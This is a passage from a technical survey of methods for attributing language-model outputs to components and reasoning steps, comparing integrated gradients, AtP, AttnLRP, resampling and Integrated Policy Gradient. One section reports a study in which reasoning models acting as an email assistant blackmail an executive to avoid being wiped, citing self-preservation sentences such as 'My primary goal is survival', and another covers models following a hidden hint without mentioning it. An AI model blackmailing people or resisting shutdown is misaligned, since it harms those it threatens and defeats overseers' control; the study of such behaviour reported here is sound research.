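Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 test of how well a method ranks a model's components. Each example is a pair of texts with different answers, such as two addition problems. The test keeps the k highest-ranked components as they were for the first text, and gives all the others the values they had for the second. It then measures how much of the first text's behaviour remains:

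faithfulness(k) = (D(k) − D(none)) / (D(all) − D(none))

D is the logit of the first text's answer minus the logit of the second text's answer, measured when the test keeps k components, none of them, or all of them. Faithfulness is 0 when the test keeps no components and 1 when it keeps them all. The score, called CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%.

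A random ranking scores about 0.25. Its faithfulness typically stays near zero until the test keeps half the components, then rises to 1, so the area under the curve is a triangle with base 0.5 and height 1. A good ranking can score above 1, because leaving out components that reduce the logit difference can make it larger than in the unaltered model.

The table shows validation results for rankings of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The arithmetic columns are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the average covers all 12 combinations of task and model.

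| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 points | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.29 |
| RelP | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| AtP | 0.95 | 0.94 | – |
| AtP\* | 0.95 | 0.94 | – |
| Exact patching, one component at a time | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
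| Matryoshka Attribution | **1.67** | **1.54** | **2.06** |

On arithmetic, input × gradient is hardly better than a random ranking. Integrated gradients are not much better with five points, but they match exact patching with ten, and using thirty gives no further improvement.

Across all tasks, ten-point integrated gradients do better than exact patching of one component at a time. The gap is widest when Llama has to complete a sentence with the right name, where integrated gradients score 1.52 and exact patching scores 0.42. Redundancy is a plausible reason, because removing a component that has a backup changes little. Integrated gradients move the whole input along the path, so the backup changes too.

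Ordinary input × gradient and AtP use the same formula, except that Kramár and colleagues define AtP's score as an absolute value. This can explain why their scores differ. If the gradient gives a crucial component the wrong sign, a signed ranking puts it last, below components that do nothing, and the model can't produce the answer until almost every component has been restored. An absolute ranking puts the same component near the top. But it also keeps components that actually work against the answer, which would explain why AtP stays just below 1. The two fixes in AtP\* don't change either arithmetic score.

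Splitting credit at products also seems to matter. Arora and colleagues tried a version of RelP that sends ordinary gradients through the attention weights, and it scored 0.28 on addition. AttnLRP also sends credit through the attention weights but halves it at each product in attention, and it scored 1.21.

How well input × gradient performs depends heavily on the size of the components being ranked. In further tests on four arithmetic tasks, Arora and colleagues ranked whole heads and MLP blocks, then single MLP neurons at each token. For whole components, input × gradient scored 0.14 on all four tasks, slightly below random rankings, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. For single neurons, input × gradient scored between 1.00 and 1.60, at least as well as integrated gradients on every task.

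However, CPR is not very informative about small sets of components, because half of its range covers sets that contain more than half of them. Arora and colleagues therefore propose a second score, Compactness, which gives small sets more weight and measures how often the right answer still has the higher logit. Input × gradient scored 0.27 to 0.38 on Compactness for neurons, and integrated gradients scored 0.49 to 0.55.

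Replacing one neuron is a small change, so a gradient can estimate its effect accurately enough. Replacing a whole MLP write is a large change, so the product g · m, which applies a single gradient to the whole write, may be inaccurate. Accuracy also depends on the task. On four tests of subject–verb agreement, input × gradient scored nearly the same as integrated gradients, even for whole components. All these tests use short texts with a one-token answer, so they don't show how either method would rank the steps of a long trace.

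Arora and colleagues' own method learns a ranking by gradient descent. At each training step, it draws a random number k, keeps roughly the top k components, replaces the others, and adjusts the scores to favour the right answer. Because it evaluates components in groups, it can account for backups. Its lead comes partly from training on nearly the same quantity that CPR measures. Still, a version without the learning averaged only 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients. The full version used 500 backward passes per task, so applying the same idea to the steps of a single trace would take far more computation than one gradient score.

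### Integrated gradients on reasoning traces

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested integrated gradients on long responses from two reasoning models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models had to judge whether the author of a story was in the wrong. In some prompts, the user suggested that the author was. Im and colleagues ran each model on the same finished response with and without the suggestion, and compared its next-token probabilities at every position.

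They then trained a small network to make the model's predictions under one prompt match its predictions under the other. At each token, the network adds a vector, called an edit, to the residual stream halfway through the model's layers. For DeepSeek, the edits removed 47.8% of the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

Im and colleagues used integrated gradients, with 16 points between no edits and full edits, to divide this improvement among the tokens. To check the scores, they removed one edit at a time and reran the later layers. For each response, they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, then calculated the rank correlation between score and measured effect. The table gives the median correlation across responses.

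| Score | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | **0.58** | **0.68** |
| Length of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Edit length is similar to write magnitude, since both measure the size of a vector that goes into the residual stream. It predicts part of the effect, but integrated gradients predict more. However, the network learned these edits specifically to change the model's predictions, so their length may be more informative than that of an ordinary MLP write.

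RelP's poor result could have two causes. Im and colleagues took its gradient at a single point, with no edits in place, and they also changed the rules of backpropagation. Ordinary gradient × edit at the same point would show which was responsible, but they don't report it.

The choice of test edits also favours integrated gradients. Half of the edits were chosen for their large scores, so the correlations mostly measure whether high-scoring edits matter more than random ones. Im and colleagues found lower correlations when they included every token of ten responses, and they suspect that most tokens have such small scores that noise determines their order. Integrated gradients may therefore find a few influential positions without ranking the rest reliably.

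Many of the highest-scoring tokens carry little meaning. In Gemma's responses, 29.5% of the four-space indentation tokens were in the top 5% by absolute score. Words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author", also scored highly.

Im and colleagues tested this pattern without the trained edits, by patching the model's own activations from one prompt condition into the other. Patching the question and the filler tokens (whitespace in Gemma, newlines and punctuation in DeepSeek) removed 16.2% of the divergence in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens consistently removed less.

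So the scores identified positions that carry some of the suggestion's influence, though most of the divergence remained. Massive activations also tend to fall on punctuation and line breaks, so anyone who excludes those spikes from a step's score should exclude only the spikes, not every token that looks like filler.

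## Influence that passes through newly written text

Integrated gradients and similar repairs give a better estimate of a step's effect on a finished text, but they omit the effect it has by changing which text the model writes. Each token is a discrete choice, and a slight change to an earlier activation usually doesn't change that choice. If "419" has a probability of 0.90 and the change lowers it to 0.89, the trace most likely still contains "419", with the same embedding. Backpropagation can show how an activation affects the probability of a later token, but not what would have followed if the model had written a different token.

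An ordinary gradient through a finished trace estimates only a reasoning step's effect when the later text is held fixed. MLP write size doesn't capture influence that passes through newly written text either, because it doesn't depend on later text.

### A plan that works only through the text

Suppose a model writes a plan, then perhaps a correct intermediate value, and then an answer. It writes the correct value with probability 0.9 if the plan is in the text and 0.2 if it isn't. The answer is right with probability 0.95 if the value is in the text and 0.1 if it isn't, whether or not the plan is there.

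probability of a right answer with the plan = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865

probability of a right answer without the plan = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.270

The plan's total effect is the difference, 0.595. If we delete the plan from a finished trace that contains the value and keep everything else, the answer is still right with probability 0.95, so the fixed-text effect is zero. The gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the plan's activations is also zero. Averaging the gradient along a path gives zero too, because it is zero at every point.

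Planning sentences had high counterfactual importance in the resampling experiments described earlier. The example suggests that they would rank lower by gradient-scaled attribution to the answer. This is only a prediction, and real plans may not meet the example's assumptions. Bogdan and colleagues found that planning sentences are among those that receive the most attention from "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few particular earlier sentences, while calculations receive very little. If later positions take useful information directly from a plan, its fixed-text effect isn't zero. Comparing gradient scores with resampling scores for the same sentences, grouped by sentence type, would test the prediction.

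The prediction also depends on the target. If the target is the log-probability of the sentence that states the value, removing the plan lowers it by log(0.9 / 0.2) = 1.50. A gradient score averaged over later steps, like the one Nikankin and colleagues used, could therefore detect the plan's influence. In this example, we can also calculate the total effect by multiplying two separate effects. The plan raises the probability of the value by 0.70, and the value raises the probability of a right answer by 0.85, so the total effect is 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595. Multiplying works because only one thing in the later text affects the answer, and we know what it is. A real plan may change dozens of sentences, and a finished trace contains only one of the texts that could have followed.

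Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, makes the same distinction for AI agents, whose steps include tool calls and document retrievals. A step's direct effect is its effect on the outcome when all later actions are held fixed, while its total effect also includes how later actions respond. The two can have opposite signs. In one of Mahale's examples, changing a step moves the outcome by −0.10 if later steps stay fixed and by +0.30 if they respond, because the effect through later steps is +0.40. The examples are small invented chains, and Mahale didn't test them on a language model.

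Mahale also warns that a direct effect can depend on later steps the system would rarely have taken. In the planning example, the model would write a trace with the value but no plan only a fifth of the time. Mahale therefore reports how likely the fixed steps are after the change.

Letting later steps respond causes a different problem, because they may also change by chance. In another of Mahale's chains, a step with no influence and the decisive step both score −0.50 when new runs are compared with the single original outcome. The scores are equal because redrawing the later steps produces the same average outcome in both cases. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by comparing continuations sampled with and without a sentence. On Mahale's chain, this comparison gives 0 for the step with no influence and 0.45 for the decisive one.

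### Steps that the model writes again

The reverse of the planning example is also possible. Suppose a step states a value that the model needs. Deleting the step from the finished trace lowers the probability of a right answer from 0.95 to 0.30, a fixed-text effect of 0.65. But if the model writes new text after the deletion, it states the value again 98% of the time. The probability of a right answer is then 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.937, so the total effect is only 0.013. An accurate fixed-text score would rank this step far above the plan, while resampling would rank it far below.

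Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar case in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had a tiny causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Its fixed-text effect could still be large, since the model can copy a decision that is already in the text.

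To study steps that come back, Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they must resample before its content stays away:

1. Resample the trace from the sentence's position.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the count and resample again from that new sentence.
4. Otherwise, stop.

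If the content comes back with the same probability r each time, the expected resilience is r / (1 − r). This is 1 when r is 0.5 and 49 when r is 0.98, the value in the example.

They also define a version of counterfactual importance for content that never comes back:

counterfactual++ importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | no sentence Tⱼ with j ≥ i is similar to Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

Here Tⱼ are the sentences of the new trace, and A and A′ are again the final answers with and without Sᵢ. Ordinary counterfactual importance requires only the first new sentence to differ from Sᵢ. For the repeated value, the ordinary measure is about 0.002 and the new measure is 1.50. The new measure is harder to estimate because the value reappears in all but about 2 of 100 ordinary rollouts.

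Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The scenario reveals that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model classified each response as blackmail or not.

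Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models. They had a resilience of about 1 to 4 and a counterfactual++ importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for all sentence types, but counterfactual++ importance was higher for sentences that state a plan.

The result for plans follows partly from how the measure is defined. One planning sentence proposes an email that threatens to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the wipe. Rollouts that never contain anything similar will mostly lack blackmail, even if the sentence only records a decision the model had already made. Counterfactual++ importance selects rollouts by what happens after the intervention, so a sentence can score highly because it is a sign of the outcome rather than a cause. This problem doesn't easily explain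 the low scores for self-preservation, because the models blackmailed about as often when such sentences were absent. Macar and colleagues still don't treat the low scores as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

### How edits and hints affect later text

The total effect of an edit also depends on whether the model continues from the new sentence or ignores it. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that express doubt, raise ethical concerns or suggest alternatives. Some were handwritten, and some came from other models or from the same model in another context. Others were on-policy, meaning the model itself had produced them at that point in the trace.

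The on-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate far more than the other insertions, whose effects were mostly near zero, and some kinds of on-policy sentence eliminated blackmail. In the text right around the insertion, the model ignored 11% of on-policy sentences and 25% to 28% of the others. On mathematics problems, however, it ignored 32% of on-policy sentences and only 9% of handwritten ones. The on-policy sentences may also have had larger effects on blackmail because they were more specific to the situation. So an edit's small effect may mean only that the model ignored that wording, but resampled text isn't always the stronger intervention.

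In another experiment, they gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first i sentences of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. No later position could attend to the removed hint, so any remaining influence had to come through the written text.

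The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was kept. The increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. Some increase would have occurred without a hint, because all the chosen traces ended in that answer and their later sentences led toward it. Unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would have been a useful control. If the gradual pattern holds, a ranking of single steps could miss influence spread over the whole trace.

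### A gradient across sampled text

Although backpropagation can't pass through a sampled token, we can still calculate how a small change to an activation affects the average outcome over many sampled texts. Let h be an activation at the step, c a continuation up to the answer, p(c | h) its probability, and R(c, h) the probability of a right answer after c. The overall probability of a right answer is

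V(h) = Σ p(c | h) · R(c, h), summed over all continuations

By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

∇V(h) = Σ p(c | h) · ∇R(c, h) + Σ R(c, h) · ∇p(c | h)

The first part is the fixed-text gradient, averaged over continuations. The second is the text route. There are far too many continuations to add up, but ∇p = p · ∇log p, so the second part is also an average that we can estimate by sampling:

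text-route gradient = average of R(c, h) · ∇log p(c | h) over sampled continuations

This is the score-function estimator. In reinforcement learning, it is called the policy gradient and is used to update a model's weights. Here, we take the gradient with respect to an activation and leave the weights unchanged. For each sampled text, an ordinary backward pass computes how changing the activation would make that text more probable, and the estimator scales the result by how well the text turned out. If we also sample the answer and replace R with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same formula covers both parts.

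In the planning example, let the probability of writing the value be sigmoid(z), and suppose the plan raises z from −1.39 to 2.20. At 2.20, the slope of log p is 0.1 for continuations with the value and −0.9 for those without it. The text-route gradient is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.0765

The ordinary gradient was zero. Multiplying 0.0765 by the change in z, 3.58, gives an estimate of 0.274, less than half the true effect of 0.595. Saturation causes the shortfall, and averaging the gradient along the path from z = −1.39 to z = 2.20 before multiplying recovers 0.595.

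The estimator can be very noisy because every later token whose probability depends on h adds a term, even if the token has nothing to do with the answer. These irrelevant terms average to zero but vary between rollouts. Suppose the plan slightly affects 1,000 such tokens, and each adds a random term with a standard deviation of 0.1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the estimate from one rollout then has a standard deviation of about 2.9, while the quantity we want is 0.0765.

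Subtracting a constant from the reward reduces this noise. The average doesn't change, because the probabilities of all continuations always sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log p zero. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.865 lowers the standard deviation to 1.1. Even so, reducing the standard error to a quarter of the gradient takes about 3,300 rollouts. By comparison, 100 rollouts with the plan and 100 without it estimate the total effect of 0.595 with a standard error of 0.056.

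Scoring a step in a particular trace requires continuations that start right after that step. Each of the 144 sentences in an average trace therefore needs its own rollouts, just as in resampling, and every rollout also needs a backward pass. If we want only one number per step, the estimator saves no compute over resampling. But it can also divide the effect among the step's tokens and layers, because multiplying each MLP write by its text-route gradient scores every write from the same rollouts.

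### Integrated Policy Gradient

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, combine the policy gradient with integrated gradients. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), ranks single entries of the residual stream, which they call neurons, or features from sparse autoencoders. It doesn't rank reasoning steps. For component i, with value hₜᵢ at token t and a baseline of zero,

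IPG(i) = Σ hₜᵢ × average over the path of [ A · ∂ log p(token t) / ∂hₜᵢ ], summed over tokens

The average runs over sampled traces and over ten points between zero and the actual activation. A is the advantage, calculated here as the trace's reward minus the mean reward of a group of three or five traces for the same question, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The reward is either the correctness of the answer or a score from a separate reward model.

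As Li and colleagues write it, the formula includes only an activation's effect on the probability of the next token. It leaves out the activation's effect on later positions through attention. This omission may matter little in the late layers they study, where few attention blocks remain, but a score for reasoning steps would need to include that effect.

Setting the top-ranked features to zero in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random features lowered it only to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the score fell only from 12.1 to 10.8.

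Li and colleagues also amplified the top-ranked neurons and measured accuracy. In a separate test on part of MATH-500, they set random groups of neurons to zero while the model was writing and identified the groups whose removal lowered accuracy most. The last column of the table gives the share of the neurons in those groups that each ranking also placed in its top 5%.

| Ranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Overlap with ablation |
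|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 | – |
| Random | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 0.06 |
| Activation size | 82.6 | 63.4 | **20.0** | 25.8 | – |
| Integrated gradients, fixed text | 82.9 | 64.4 | 13.3 | 29.3 | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP, fixed text | 83.6 | 64.0 | 16.7 | 28.3 | 0.08 |
| IPG | **84.6** | **65.8** | **20.0** | **33.3** | **0.31** |

The overlap column is the strongest evidence that measuring influence through sampled text matters. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose traces averaged about 4,000 tokens, IPG's overlap was 0.25, while the fixed-text methods stayed at the chance level of about 0.06. This fits the architecture, because a neuron in a late layer affects later text mainly through the next token. But the methods also had different targets, which may explain part of the difference in overlap. IPG used a reward for the outcome, while the fixed-text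 methods used the log-probability of the answer the model had written, whether right or wrong.

The gains from amplification are less convincing. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 points. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying the neurons with the largest activations gave higher accuracy on MATH-500 than amplifying the neurons IPG selected (43.0% against 42.4%), and amplifying random neurons gave slightly better results than IPG's on GPQA.

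The choice of reward also mattered. In a separate comparison on the Qwen model, IPG with answer correctness as the reward reached 64.2% on MATH-500, no better than integrated gradients with fixed text, and 26.8% on GPQA, no better than random neurons. Much of IPG's lead in the table may therefore come from the reward model. Correctness can also be an uninformative reward in small groups. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, 59% of groups of five contain only right answers, and every answer in those groups gets an advantage of zero.

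IPG works with relatively few examples. On GSM8K, accuracy after amplification rose from 82.8% with one problem to 83.5% with 50 and 83.6% with 500. IPG can average a neuron's score over every token of every problem, so much of the noise cancels. A sentence in one trace occurs only once, so its score can't be averaged this way.

### When the later text should stay fixed

The total effect is the right measure of what would have happened if the model had written something else, but the fixed-text effect is more suitable for studying how the model used a particular trace. In the running example, sentence 13 helps explain why the trace contains a decimal conversion at all. If we want to know which written statements the model relied on when it explained the leading zero in sentence 66, we should keep the sentences between 13 and 66, because replacing them would change the trace we are trying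 to explain. Wei and colleagues make this case for their own method, which explains the specific steps a user might see.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests whether the model follows a step when it produces its answer. It makes small changes to the numbers in the step and then asks for the final answer immediately, both with the preceding steps intact and with their numbers changed too. The model writes no further reasoning, so the test leaves out any influence the step would have had through later text. A step that sets out a plan could have almost no effect on this test and still determine whether the model later reaches the right answer.
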